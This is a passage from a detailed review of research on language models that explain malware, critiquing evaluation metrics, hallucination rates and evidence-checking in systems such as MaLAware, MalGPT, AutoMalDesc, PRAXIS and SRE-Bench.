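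The false sentence shares nine of the reference's ten words and seven of its nine word pairs, while the true one shares none. BERTScore would rate the true sentence higher than word overlap does, because "client data" is close in meaning to "customer records", but it would still give the false one a high score. If the nine shared words matched at 0.98 and the remaining word at 0.85, the score would be 0.967, or about 0.81 after rescaling. Whether the company has to notify its customers depends on the word that differs, but that word counts no more toward the score than "back" does.

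Similarity scores have some value. Lu and colleagues trained a metric for malware summaries and found that its scores tended to rise with their ten raters' marks. But the raters judged whether a summary was usable, which is a looser standard than whether every statement in it is true, and off-the-shelf metrics lack that training.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of score. Gravereaux and Islam (2025), in *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, trained a small model to put SHAP results into words for analysts. Its explanations of 50 files averaged 0.11 on ROUGE-L and 0.75 on semantic similarity, which converts each whole text into one list of numbers and compares the lists. They conclude that the model captured the meaning and varied the wording. That may be right, but any two texts about malware features will share much of their meaning,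 and Gravereaux and Islam give no score for mismatched pairs.

### MaLAware: a sandbox report in a paragraph

Saha and colleagues built MaLAware partly to help executives and legal advisers without technical training understand how serious an infection is. The tool starts with a report from Cuckoo, a free sandbox. A script removes material the team considers irrelevant, including timestamps, file sizes and the hashes that identify files. A language model then reads what is left, connects the events and writes a summary, which a second script tidies.

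Shortening the report makes sense for small models, which handle long input poorly. But Saha and colleagues also expect the model to work out the order of events and tell cause from effect, and the removed timestamps would have helped with that. An analyst will also need the removed hash to search other computers for the same file.

No suitable reference texts existed, so the team wrote a description of each of 133 malicious files from MalwareBazaar, a public collection, using their own analysis and services such as VirusTotal. One advantage of these references is that specialists wrote them. However, each file has only one reference, written in the style of the people who built the tool, and some of the facts may come from sources that the model never saw.

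Saha and colleagues print one example of a sandbox record with the description they wrote for it. The example shows how quickly an expert moves from evidence to interpretation.

| What the sandbox recorded | What the description adds |
|---|---|
| The program changed important.docx and credentials.txt. | The files are "important", and the change suggests "data tampering or encryption". |
| It created malware.exe in a folder for application data. | This indicates "malicious payload deployment". |
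| It created tempfile.tmp in the folder for temporary files. | This indicates "temporary data usage". |

The inferences are plausible, but the record does not show what changed inside the two documents. Encrypted documents would have to be restored from a backup, whereas an added line of text would be a much smaller problem. The record also contains no sign that credentials.txt left the computer, and the employee needs to know whether it did before changing every password in the file. The words "suggesting" and "indicating" mark the guesses but are easy to overlook.

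Because this description is a reference text, the guesses in it also affect the scores. An explanation that listed only the four file events would lose marks for leaving out the interpretation, and one that included a guess of "encryption" would gain marks even if the program hadn't encrypted anything.

The paper's introduction has a similar problem. Saha and colleagues imagine an analyst who uses MaLAware to report that malware is "exfiltrating customer data via encrypted channels". A sandbox is a test machine that holds no real customer data. It can record that a program collected files and opened an encrypted connection, but someone has to check the infected computer to learn whose data it held.

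Two systems for analysts are designed to keep the model closer to the recorded evidence. In *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), the prompt restricts Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to observed behaviour but also requires an estimate of the malware family, which is an inference. The system in *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) links supported statements to the sandbox evidence behind them, and an analyst must approve, edit or reject the draft. A lawyer could not check those links but would at least get a text that an analyst had checked.

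### How hard the summaries were to read

Saha and colleagues tried MaLAware with five open models of seven or eight billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore F1 | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.388 | 0.189 | 0.636 | 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.365 | 0.200 | 0.614 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.339 | 0.179 | 0.602 | 31.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.175 | 0.115 | 0.491 | 40.2 |
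| Falcon-7B | 0.152 | 0.096 | 0.475 | 19.1 |

Qwen came first on most measures of content, but its reading ease score of 19.1 is well within the "very difficult" range. If its sentences averaged 20 words, its words averaged almost two syllables, compared with about one and a half in plain English with sentences of the same length. Llama 2 wrote the easiest text, but its score of 40.2 is still "difficult", and its content scores were among the worst.

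Across the models, more accurate text was not consistently harder to read. Falcon's text was as hard to read as Qwen's and resembled the references least. Mistral nearly matched Qwen on content, scored higher on ROUGE-L and was 16 points easier to read. Mistral looks like the better choice of the two for an executive, though Saha and colleagues are too generous in calling its summaries easy to read.

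Llama 2 and Falcon were also at a disadvantage because the team used their base versions, which continue a text in a likely way, whereas the other three models had further training to follow instructions. A base model may respond to a request for a summary with fragments or repetition, and short fragments score as easy to read. The paper contains no output from any of the five models, so Llama 2's score of 40.2 may not reflect plain writing.

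The references may also have led the models to write difficult prose. Even without its four file names, the human-written description of the file activity has a reading ease of only about 9. A model that imitated phrases such as "malicious payload deployment" would score better on ROUGE and worse on reading ease. One example doesn't show how hard the other 132 are to read, and Saha and colleagues give no average. But experts who write references for a tool aimed at lawyers should probably use language that lawyers can understand.

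Asking for smoother text can make explanations less accurate. In *AutoMalDesc* (2025), a project on explaining scripts, the more readable of two versions was sometimes less precise and biased towards presenting scripts as malicious.

### MalGPT: references written by ChatGPT

Saqib and colleagues trained their own model, MalGPT, to explain malware to people without a background in security. MalGPT takes a program file and extracts measurements from its header, the functions the program imports and exports, the readable text, and a graph of the disassembled code. Separate neural networks convert each kind of material into numbers, and another network sets how much weight each gets when they are combined. A text generator of the same general type as ChatGPT then writes the explanation.

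The dataset has 1,702 files, some harmless and the rest from four malware families. Saqib and colleagues trained the system on 80% of the files and kept the other 20%, about 340, for testing. They write in the abstract that they created the reference texts by analysing the files manually. In the dataset section, they write that they downloaded VirusTotal's report on each file and had ChatGPT turn it into an analyst-style description. They say they verified the descriptions but don't explain how.

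MalGPT could not fully reproduce the references because they contain facts from VirusTotal, such as which antivirus products had cleared a file, that nobody could work out from the file itself. A model trained on such examples learns to write similar statements whether or not it has any basis for them. One MalGPT explanation mentions 49 signs of infection and 62 "whitelisting results", which look like figures from a VirusTotal report, although MalGPT was never given one.

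Some of the references are also wrong, or at least contradict each other. The reference for a file from the Firseria family places it in "the ransomware family", while another gives Firseria as an example of a potentially unwanted application, the industry's term for nuisance software such as unwanted advertising programs. A manager would treat ransomware as an emergency but might not even be told about a potentially unwanted application. MalGPT wrote that the first file was infected with adware, which may well be more accurate. That answer would have lowered its score, because the score depends on agreement with the reference.

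With all its inputs, MalGPT scored 0.082 on ROUGE-L and 0.814 on BERTScore. If an explanation and its reference were each 100 words long, a ROUGE-L score of 0.082 would mean they shared about eight words in the same order, and most of those could be words like "the", "of" and "and". Saqib and colleagues treat the BERTScore as evidence of high-quality explanations, but they do not name the language model used to compute it. If they used RoBERTa-large without rescaling, the explanations were no closer to their references than random pairs of sentences are to each other. Whole paragraphs may score differently from single sentences, so this comparison is a reason to distrust the 0.814 but does not prove it meaningless.

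The printed examples are more concerning. For one harmless file, the reference text is mostly reassurance that antivirus products found nothing malicious. MalGPT's explanation of the same file begins with "the disruptive AVG expired botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, while AVG is an antivirus brand, and "AVG expired" sounds like a garbled software notice. The explanation then names the chipmaker NVIDIA as a mechanism for responding to malware and ends by listing "hfsadware" among clean programs that people can trust, though another MalGPT explanation calls HFSAdware high-risk.

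Saqib and colleagues print this example with the invented parts coloured, and they list hallucination among the system's limitations. But they count only classification errors, not how many test explanations contain invented statements, so inventions like the botnet could be rare or typical. The part of MalGPT that sorts files into families was about 98% accurate, but a system can classify a file correctly and still explain it falsely. A reader who has learned to trust the label has good reason to believe the false explanation too.

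Wang and colleagues expect non-experts to find text from language models easier to understand than SHAP charts. They compared five models' explanations of malicious PowerShell scripts with explanations from VirusTotal, and every model scored between 82.5% and 84.5% on BERTScore. The same models differed widely at detection. Google's Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 28% of harmless scripts and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, only 1.5%, yet their explanations scored 83.5% and 84.4%. These results are compatible because explaining and detecting are different tasks, but such similar BERTScores are little help in choosing a model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore "does not fully capture factual correctness" and plan to ask human experts next.

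### Does it help to give the model more to read?

When a language model invents facts, a natural response is to supply it with real ones. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. To find them, the program splits the documents into passages and uses a second, smaller model to turn each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. It also turns the question into an embedding, then picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

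Ng and Milani Fard (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis*, tested whether retrieval improves explanations of malware. They used VirusTotal's reports on the 1,702 files from the MalGPT project and a library of 26 documents, which included MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, guidance on good practice and lists of malware families. They prompted three models, with and without retrieval, to write reports in ten parts, including a non-technical summary and recommended actions for technical and non-technical readers. For retrieval, they used either MiniLM, a small free embedding model, or a larger one from OpenAI.

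| Model | No added documents | Documents found with MiniLM | Documents found with OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.8407 | 0.8184 | 0.8493 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8617 | 0.8583 | 0.8582 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.0000 | 0.8778 | 0.9047 |

Five of the six BERTScores with added documents are lower than the score without them. Ng and Milani Fard conclude that retrieval often makes explanations worse, because it distracts the model with loosely related material.

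GPT-5.1 got a perfect score because Ng and Milani Fard compared its report, written without added documents, with itself. This is a weakness of the test, since any change to the report would have lowered the score, even an improvement. Language models also tend to word things differently each time, so a second GPT-5.1 report without added documents might well have scored below 1 too. Ng and Milani Fard report no such repeat, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop came from retrieval.

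In the remaining four comparisons, GPT-OSS's score fell by 0.022 with MiniLM and rose by 0.009 with the OpenAI embeddings, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by between 0.003 and 0.004 with either. Ng and Milani Fard regard differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as the smallest that matter. By that standard, retrieval made one result worse and left the other three roughly unchanged.

Even that one result shows only that the report became less like GPT-5.1's, not that it became worse. Ng and Milani Fard describe scores from 0.80 to 0.85 as moderate quality, but unrelated sentences score about 0.83 with RoBERTa-large. That model accepts only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. If they used it without splitting up the reports, the score may cover little more than the opening parts.

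The result for the choice of embeddings is somewhat firmer. Both GPT-OSS and GPT-5.1 wrote explanations further from the reference when given passages retrieved with MiniLM than with OpenAI's embedding model, which fits the explanation that a weaker search retrieves poorer passages. Ng and Milani Fard also set the search to accept fairly loose matches because they wanted to see whether retrieved passages would distract the models, so a stricter search might have done less harm.

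Their argument is sensible regardless of how reliable the scores are. A VirusTotal report already lists what the file did. A general document about malware can't add to that list and can only lead the model to describe what such files usually do. Analysts already know the background, so the extra reading is probably not worthwhile for them.

Background could still help a non-specialist, such as a manager who doesn't know what the registry is and is reading about a registry key from the sandbox report. Ng and Milani Fard's test could not detect this benefit, because they gave each report a single score for its similarity to GPT-5.1's and did not score the non-technical summary separately. Their finding also doesn't apply to systems that retrieve evidence instead of background. *TraceRAG* (2025), for example, retrieves further pieces of an Android app's own code during the analysis and attaches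 them to the report.

### The same file explained to three people

In *Design and Development of a Human-Centered Explainable Malware Classification System*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Ali (2026) takes differences between readers more seriously than the other projects do. Ali trained several classifiers on 2,000 Windows files, half of them malicious, and the best reached 97% accuracy. SHAP and a related method, LIME, then listed the features that had most influenced the classifier's score for a file. A hand-written glossary explained about 50 of these features, for example that high randomness in a file suggests packing or encryption.

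Two small language models, DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), turned the list into three texts, for an analyst, a manager and an end user. The analyst's prompt asked for technical evidence and next steps. The manager's prompt asked for a risk level and a decision to block, investigate or allow the file. The end user's prompt asked for everyday language and banned words such as "entropy". Both models ran on an ordinary computer, so no file data had to leave the organisation, which would have addressed the concern of most analysts in the Hitachi trial.

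For one malicious file, Llama generated an explanation that included instructions for the end user to delete the file immediately without opening it, and a comparison of the alert to a warning light on a car's dashboard. Anyone could follow this explanation, but whether the advice is good depends on the setting, since a company analyst might want to examine the file before it is deleted.

The text for the manager about the same file describes a "significant risk to our system's stability and data integrity", but nothing in the evidence concerns stability or data. The most influential features were details of how the file was built, such as the version number of a programming tool. These details don't show what the program does when it runs. The language model was given the classifier's verdict that the file was malicious, and it added the consequences that malware generally has. Simplifying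 the text removed the technical terms, which were the only clue that the system had no information about behaviour.

Even the analyst's version contains an error in how it interprets the evidence. It cites the "presence" of relocations and debug information as suspicious, but both features have the value 0, which means the file contains neither. An analyst who looked at the numbers beside the text would catch this.

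Ali measured difficulty with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of American schooling a text requires. The scores cover 96 explanations of only four files, produced with different combinations of classifier, feature method and language model.

| Intended reader | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 9.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Manager | 10.6 | 14.9 | 12.7 |
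| End user | 6.6 | 9.6 | 8.1 |

The texts for end users are the easiest to read, at about the level of a 14-year-old. Assuming 20-word sentences, the summaries from MaLAware's best model would score between grades 15 and 16. So a prompt that asks for everyday words and bans technical ones seems to produce simpler English, even from very small models. But both models wrote harder text for managers than for analysts, although the prompts were meant to do the opposite. Business language also has many long words. Ali compares the analyst and end-user scores and calls the three-level design a success, but doesn't discuss the scores for managers.

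The thesis also measures whether the explanations stick to the evidence by counting how many of the five most influential features each text names. The texts for analysts named 51% of them on average. Those for managers and end users named none, which is unsurprising because their prompts discouraged technical terms. Ali takes the measure as support for the claim that all the explanations rest on the classifier's evidence, but it can't show whether those for managers and end users do.

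Ali rejects ROUGE for this task because no single explanation is the correct one, and acknowledges that a formal user study was outside the scope of the thesis. Ali still concludes that the findings "strongly suggest" that combining feature methods with language models improves trust and usability. That conclusion goes too far without a user study, since the findings are the reading levels, the count of feature names and Ali's own assessment of the texts. Trust would also not be a good result in every case, because a manager who trusted the warning about data integrity would be relying on something the model had made up.

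## Tests of whether an explanation is true

Testing whether an explanation is true requires comparing it with the program it describes. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026. Their results do not give a single error rate, because explanations go wrong in different ways and each test catches only some kinds of error.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose the program on the employee's laptop starts at login, copies the passwords saved in the browser and sends them to a server. Each of these explanations fails in a different way.

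| Error | Explanation | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The program deletes the saved passwords. | It copies them. |
| Omission | The program starts every time the employee logs in. | This is true, but it leaves out the theft. |
| Unsupported inference | The attackers have used the passwords to get into the company's bank account. | They may have, but nothing in the code or the sandbox report shows it. |
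| Correct verdict, wrong reason | The program is malicious because it starts at login. | It is malicious, but OneDrive also starts at login. |

Someone who can read the code can catch the false statement by looking up what the program does with the passwords. Catching the omission requires a full list of the program's behaviour, because everything the explanation does say is true. The claim about the bank account might turn out to be correct, so the test is whether any evidence supports it. A test that scores only the verdict will pass the last explanation.

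*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a study of language models in threat research, describes a false statement that would be easy to miss. A model reported a commit ID, which identifies one version of a project's source code, as the hash of a malicious file. An analyst who searched a company's computers for that hash would find nothing and might conclude that they were uninfected. The study's expert reviewers also asked for more detail about the malware in summaries that were correct but thin.

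"Wrong reason" can also mean that the reason a model gives is not what led it to its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests for this by finding which parts of a question affect the answer most and checking whether the explanation mentions them. It tested three models on questions unrelated to malware and found plausible explanations that misrepresented what had led to the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that explanations generally helped other models predict what the explaining model would do, although some led every predictor to the wrong prediction.

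For the laptop's owner, whether an explanation is true of the program matters more than whether it matches a reference text. An explanation could match the SHAP-based reference texts of Gravereaux and Islam perfectly and still be false.

### A model trained on its own explanations

*AutoMalDesc*, by researchers at the security company CrowdStrike and the University of Bucharest, describes a model that explains scripts. Expert descriptions are expensive, so the team had the model write most of its own training examples:

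1. The team collected 900 scripts and used detection rules, sandbox runs and expert review to establish which were malicious. Llama 3.3 then described each script with the help of its sandbox report.
2. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on these examples. The resulting model, V1, reads a script and gives a verdict, the programming language and a description.
3. V1 processed another 157,126 scripts from VirusTotal, at three different levels of randomness.
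4. Filters discarded about a third of the results. They removed incomplete answers, scripts whose verdict changed between runs, verdicts with less than 90% confidence, and descriptions that contradicted their own verdict.
5. The team trained a second version, V2, on the original 900 examples and the 101,277 that remained.

None of these filters checks whether a description is true. A smaller language model checked each description only for contradictions with its verdict, and it removed just 219 examples. A description that gave the right verdict for a wrong reason would pass every filter and be used for training.

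V1's descriptions use phrases typical of sandbox reports, although V1 had no sandbox reports to work from. "Writes data to a remote process" appears in ten of the original descriptions and 141 of V1's. The CrowdStrike team takes this as a sign that V1 learned to recognise from code the behaviour a sandbox would have observed. They may be right, since the phrase became rarer as a share of all descriptions, so V1 was evidently not adding it everywhere. But they do not report checking whether those 141 scripts write data to another process.

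The test set has 3,636 scripts in five languages (Bash, Batch, JavaScript, PowerShell and Python), about half of them malicious. The original Llama 3.3 gave the correct verdict on 83.1%, V1 on 89.3% and V2 on 91.5%. A third round of training brought no further gain.

About four-fifths of the improvement came from Batch, an old command language for Windows, where accuracy rose from 52.7% to 82.4%. The original model did worse on Batch than a program that called every script harmless, which would have scored 72%. At least 162 of its 388 mistakes must have been false alarms, because the Batch set contains only 226 malicious scripts to miss.

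The team had seen the same tendency when preparing the first 900 descriptions. With one early prompt, Llama described about a quarter of the harmless scripts as malicious. The final prompt, which an *AutoMalDesc* appendix reproduces, supplied the correct verdict, told the model to trust it completely and banned "uncertainty phrases". Those instructions are reasonable when experts have already established the verdict, but V2 has to reach its own, and it learned from descriptions that contain no expressions of doubt. Its verdict is wrong for roughly one script in twelve, and it will probably explain those verdicts as confidently as the correct ones.

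### What people and LLM judges preferred

The team also asked people to compare V1's and V2's descriptions of about 215 short scripts. Each person read around 20 pairs without knowing which version wrote each description, then gave a preference and a reason. *AutoMalDesc* contains two incompatible sets of results.

| Where the result appears | Preferred V1 | Preferred V2 | Rated equal |
|---|---|---|---|
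| Running text | 54 | 53 | 9 |
| Results table | 46.26% | 44.85% | 19 |

The counts in the text add up to only 116, but the percentages in the table correspond to about 99 and 96 out of 214. The text may describe a partial set of results, but the paper does not explain the difference. Either way, preferences were almost evenly split, and most people based theirs on style.

The readers found 27 hallucinations, 13 in V1's descriptions and 14 in V2's. Assuming no description had more than one, that is about 6% of the descriptions if they read 214 pairs, or about 12% if they read 116. The true rate could be higher, because the readers were asked to choose between two texts, not to check every sentence. All the scripts were under three kilobytes, and longer ones would probably be harder to describe correctly.

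Hallucinations about Batch scripts rose from three with V1 to eight with V2, even though V2 was better at detecting malicious ones. Eleven cases are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to treat better detection as evidence of truer explanations.

The CrowdStrike team then gave the same comparison to six LLM judges, language models that grade another model's text. Three chose V1 more often and three chose V2. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model that could not finish the whole set, had the widest split, choosing V1 56.2% of the time. The other five chose their more frequent pick between 50% and 53% of the time.

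*AutoMalDesc* suggests that the judges may value different qualities, but chance is a simpler explanation. A judge that chose at random in each of 215 pairs would pick V1 between 43% and 57% of the time in about 19 trials out of 20, and all six results fall within that range.

The judges' instructions were also poorly suited to catching errors. A description could earn up to five points for qualities such as technical detail and "precise cybersecurity terminology", but it lost none for false statements. The judges had to name a winner even when both descriptions had the same score. A judge could follow these instructions and still prefer the description with a made-up claim. The points for terminology would also put text written for a manager at a disadvantage.

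In another comparison, in the *AutoMalDesc* appendix, four of the six judges slightly preferred the original Llama's descriptions to V2's, though the original model had the advantage of a much more detailed prompt. Still, training raised detection accuracy by eight points without clearly improving the descriptions, as measured by these judges.

### Removing the code that a model blamed

Wang and colleagues looked for a test that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. They gave five models 196 malicious and 200 harmless PowerShell scripts. The models classified between 84% (Gemma 3) and 92% (Llama 3.3) of the scripts correctly. Each model also had to identify the passages responsible in every script it classified as malicious. The researchers removed those passages and scanned the rest of the script with VirusTotal's antivirus products.

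On average, 40.3% of the products flagged the original malicious scripts. After the removal, that share fell by 23 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. In 13% to 26% of cases, no product flagged the remainder.

This is weaker evidence that the models had found the harmful code than it first appears, because Wang and colleagues do not report removing the same number of lines at random as a control. Some antivirus products recognise a known file by fixed patterns in its contents, so they might stop recognising it after almost any substantial cut. The statistical tests show that the drop in detections was not due to chance, but they cannot show that it depended on which lines the models chose.

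GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, marked an average of 29% of the lines as malicious, and removing them lowered the share of antivirus products that flagged the code by 27.6 points. Llama 3.3 marked only 15%, and removing those lowered the share by 26.2 points. Llama may have been better at finding the lines that mattered, but the drops could also be similar because removing any sizeable part of the code confuses the products. Only a control that removes random lines could distinguish between these explanations.

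Even with that control, the experiment would test only whether a model identified the right line, not whether it described that line correctly.

Antivirus verdicts are also an imperfect standard of truth. All five models called four of the scripts labeled malicious harmless, and on average only 18% of the antivirus products had flagged them. Some of the scripts look up account details or take screenshots, which an administrator might have good reason to do.

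The five models' BERTScores were within two points of each other. GPT-OSS had the lowest score when given only the code, although removing the lines it flagged as malicious had the largest effect. BERTScore is probably similar for any two texts about malicious PowerShell, so the close scores do not show that the explanations were equally accurate.

### Checking one claim at a time

A more direct method is to split an explanation into claims and check each one against the code. *AsmRAG* (2026), which describes a malware detector that compares a program's disassembly with similar known code, reports the results of this method for 2,148 claims.

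| Type of claim | Claims checked | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, such as a constant or a loop | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Structural, such as a pattern of API calls | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Behavioural, such as a function's role in an attack | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |

The overall figure of 91% is encouraging, but half of the claims describe mechanical details that only a reverse engineer would read. Managers and lawyers need the behavioural claims, which are the least reliable. If an explanation made five behavioural claims, each with an independent 81.6% chance of being fully supported, all five would be fully supported only about 36% of the time. Errors within one explanation probably cluster, so the real figure may be higher, though still well below 91%.

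*AsmRAG* also checked 120 explanations against the original source code, which was available for some programs. It searched the source for every algorithm and constant that the explanations named. Of 527 such references, 11 (2.1%) were fabricated. Most of these gave a standard name to something similar but non-standard, such as calling a custom checksum "CRC-32". This check is strong but narrow, because a text search can confirm the name of an algorithm but not whether a function steals passwords.

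Web addresses and file names are also easy to check, and analysts act on them directly. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find these traces in 634 malicious scripts without running the scripts. Two security experts had worked out the right answers by hand.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 65.4 on F1, which combines the share of reported traces that are correct with the share of real traces found. About 31% of the traces it reported were wrong, and it missed about 38% of the real ones. It found 92% of the traces written out plainly in the script, but only 35% of those the script built through its own logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most of the latter, at 46%.

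Stronger models made different kinds of mistakes. Two of the small models often copied sample addresses from their instructions when they could not find the real ones, and an analyst would recognise those at once. The strongest models more often altered a real address slightly, for example by dropping its first characters. An analyst who blocked the altered address would leave the attacker's server reachable and might block an innocent company's site. Kim and colleagues warn that the stronger models' remaining errors are more plausible and may need closer checking.

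Ordinary software can fix some of this. When the researchers gave a small model simple tools for decoding text and trained it for the task, the share of its reported traces that were correct rose from 31% to 48%. But it still found only 1% to 3% of the traces that depended on a script's own logic.

### Android apps: right verdicts, missing evidence

A claim such as "this app steals your bank details" is harder to check than an address, because it may rest on code scattered across dozens of functions. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces MalEval, a test for such claims. It contains 230 malicious Android apps, 25 harmless ones and 62 reports by professional analysts on the malware families involved.

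Zheng and colleagues reduced the analysts' reports and the models' output to the same form. Each piece of evidence has an action, the thing acted on and a target, for example "steal, credentials, financial app". GPT-5 converted the analysts' reports, and four researchers then checked the result and corrected 28 errors. The similarity of a model's item to an analyst's is:

S = 0.6 × (action matches) + 0.3 × (thing matches) + 0.1 × (target matches)

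Each bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An item counts as correct if S is at least 0.8, so the action and the thing must both match, but the target need not. A model that reported the theft of passwords from a social-media app would get credit even if the analyst had written "banking app", a difference the phone's owner would care about.

The table gives the results for four of the seven models.

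| Model | Malicious apps judged malicious | Harmless apps judged harmless | Evidence matching the analysts' (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 40.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.6% | 36.0% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.3% | 47.8% | 24.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.7% | 88.0% | 30.0% |

Gemini recognised almost every malicious app, but little of the evidence it gave matched the analysts'. It also labelled about half of the harmless apps malicious, so its high detection rate came partly from a tendency to label apps malicious. Claude was much better at recognising harmless apps, but the test included only 25 of them, so each one changes that score by four percentage points.

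The evidence scores probably make the models look worse than they were. Most of the reports describe a malware family rather than one particular app, so a model loses marks for true observations that the analyst left out and for missing behaviours that this version of the malware may not have. In a separate check, LLM judges assessed whether the functions a model cited supported its claims, and the models scored between 58% and 92%. Many of the claims that didn't match the analysts' may therefore have been true. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

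When Zheng and colleagues added general information about each app, such as its name, version and signing details, Gemini cleared 83% of the harmless apps instead of 48%. The models' evidence scores did not consistently improve. A company that measured only verdicts would see a large improvement, but the explanations would be no better grounded in the code.

The researchers also read 350 of the models' reports and sorted the failures by cause. In 34% of failures, the model had missed the decisive evidence. In another 24%, it had found relevant evidence but not connected it. For example, one model noticed that an app stole passwords and watched notifications, but did not work out that the app was using both to rob people's financial accounts. In a further 36%, the model assigned the app to the wrong category of malware despite substantial evidence. Only 4% of failures came from misreading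 evidence, and under 3% from inferring malicious behaviour without good grounds.

By this count, omission is a far bigger problem than invention. But the 50 apps in the sample were all malicious, so the models had few chances to make groundless accusations. In a harmless app, one model treated WorkManager, a standard Android tool for scheduling background tasks, as a channel for an attacker's commands, and routine checks of the phone's status as theft of private data. Every component it mentioned was real, so checking only whether the code existed would not have revealed these errors.

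### Requiring the model to find its evidence

If models make unsupported claims, a system can require evidence before it passes a claim on. Song, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Behaviors*, built an Android malware detector called PRAXIS on this principle. It works in three stages:

1. A language model sees the app's permissions, sensitive API calls and similar signs, and guesses what harmful things the app might do.
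2. The system searches the code for functions that would carry out each guess. It looks for a starting point, a source of data and an effect, and checks that the program can get from one to the next. The model then reads the functions to judge whether they do what the guess claims.
3. The model considers the surviving behaviours together, along with whether the user would know about them and whether they fit the app's purpose.

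One of the apps imitates a banking app. The model generates the hypothesis that the app steals text messages. The system then finds code that runs when a message arrives, code that reads the message and code that sends it to a server. A messaging app might also read texts, but the fake banking app does so secretly and has no need to.

Song and colleagues documented 962 behaviours in 163 malicious apps, using public threat reports and the apps' code. They then compared the output of each stage with these behaviours.

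| Stage | Behaviours proposed | Share that were correct | Share of documented behaviours found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 4,265 | 46.5% | 97.4% |
| After the search for code | 1,519 | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| After judgement in context | 821 | 96.8% | 79.5% |

More than half of the model's initial guesses were wrong, even though every app in this set was malicious and the model had to name the signs behind each guess. Those signs mostly show what an app could do. An explanation written from those guesses might have sounded thorough while being about half false. Requiring the model to support each guess with code removed most of the errors.

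The checks also reduced false alarms. Song and colleagues collected 270 harmless apps that ask for at least nine sensitive permissions, as many backup and security apps do. PRAXIS wrongly flagged 13% of them, compared with 47% without the search for supporting code.

A result counted as correct if PRAXIS reported the same type of behaviour as the researchers, out of 50 types, so a matching report could still contain a false detail. The researchers assigned the types themselves, although two of them worked independently and mostly agreed.

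The checks also led to more omissions. The later stages discarded 172 documented behaviours that the model had guessed correctly, usually because the system could not trace the whole chain through the code or because the app's intent seemed ambiguous. If the reader is an analyst, who can investigate doubtful guesses, it may be better to keep them and mark them as unconfirmed. A home user would have no way to investigate them.

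Some behaviours are not in an app's code. Many of the behaviours that PRAXIS missed depended on material that an app fetches only while it runs, such as a web page controlled by the attacker. The code shows that the app opens a page but not what the page will contain, so an accurate explanation of that code would include only the fact that the app loads content from the internet.

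## Benchmarks for AI agents and reports from deployed tools

Most of the studies so far used models that are now one to three years old, and the model usually had to work with whatever the researchers gave it. An agent, a language model that runs tools and chooses each next step, can look for the evidence it lacks. The best agents can now work through unfamiliar compiled programs of realistic size, which GPT-4 could not have done in the early trials. Few of the tests measure whether agents also explain those programs well.

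### From one function to a whole investigation

In the Hitachi trial, GPT-4 had to explain each function without seeing the rest of the program. An agent examining the program on the employee's laptop might proceed like this:

1. It asks Ghidra for the readable text in the program and finds the name of the Run key.
2. It asks which function uses that text, and decompiles the function.
3. It follows the calls into and out of that function to learn which file the program adds to the key, and when.
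4. It renames the function in Ghidra, perhaps from FUN_14001A230 to add_to_startup, so that the new name appears wherever the program calls it.
5. It runs the program on an isolated machine and checks whether the entry appears in the registry.
6. If no entry appears, it returns to the code to find out why.

A large program can have tens of thousands of functions, far more than a model can read at once. The newsletter article *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the growing set of names and notes in the decompiler to an external memory. The agent can consult and correct these notes instead of holding the whole program in context.

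Mistakes can also spread when the agent works this way. If it wrongly names a function steal_passwords in step 4, every later function that calls it will look like part of a theft. Step 5 can catch some of these errors, because the program's behaviour doesn't depend on the names given to its functions.

### Current models on unfamiliar programs

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, which tests agents on programs that cannot have been in their training data. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing the 19 programs, which the team keeps private. The programs average about 17,000 lines of source code and include games, file compressors and simulated malware. The team compiled them in different ways and protected some against analysis, producing 262 versions with six tasks each. A model solves a version only if it completes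 all six tasks.

Keeping the programs private makes a large difference. In a side experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved every version of a compressor that the team had made by changing about 200 lines of public code. This took about ten minutes and cost two or three dollars. On the team's own compressor, Sol solved seven of eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved only three. GPT-4 may have had a similar advantage with Babuk.

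In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench on a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. These figures are for models without the safeguards that customers normally get.

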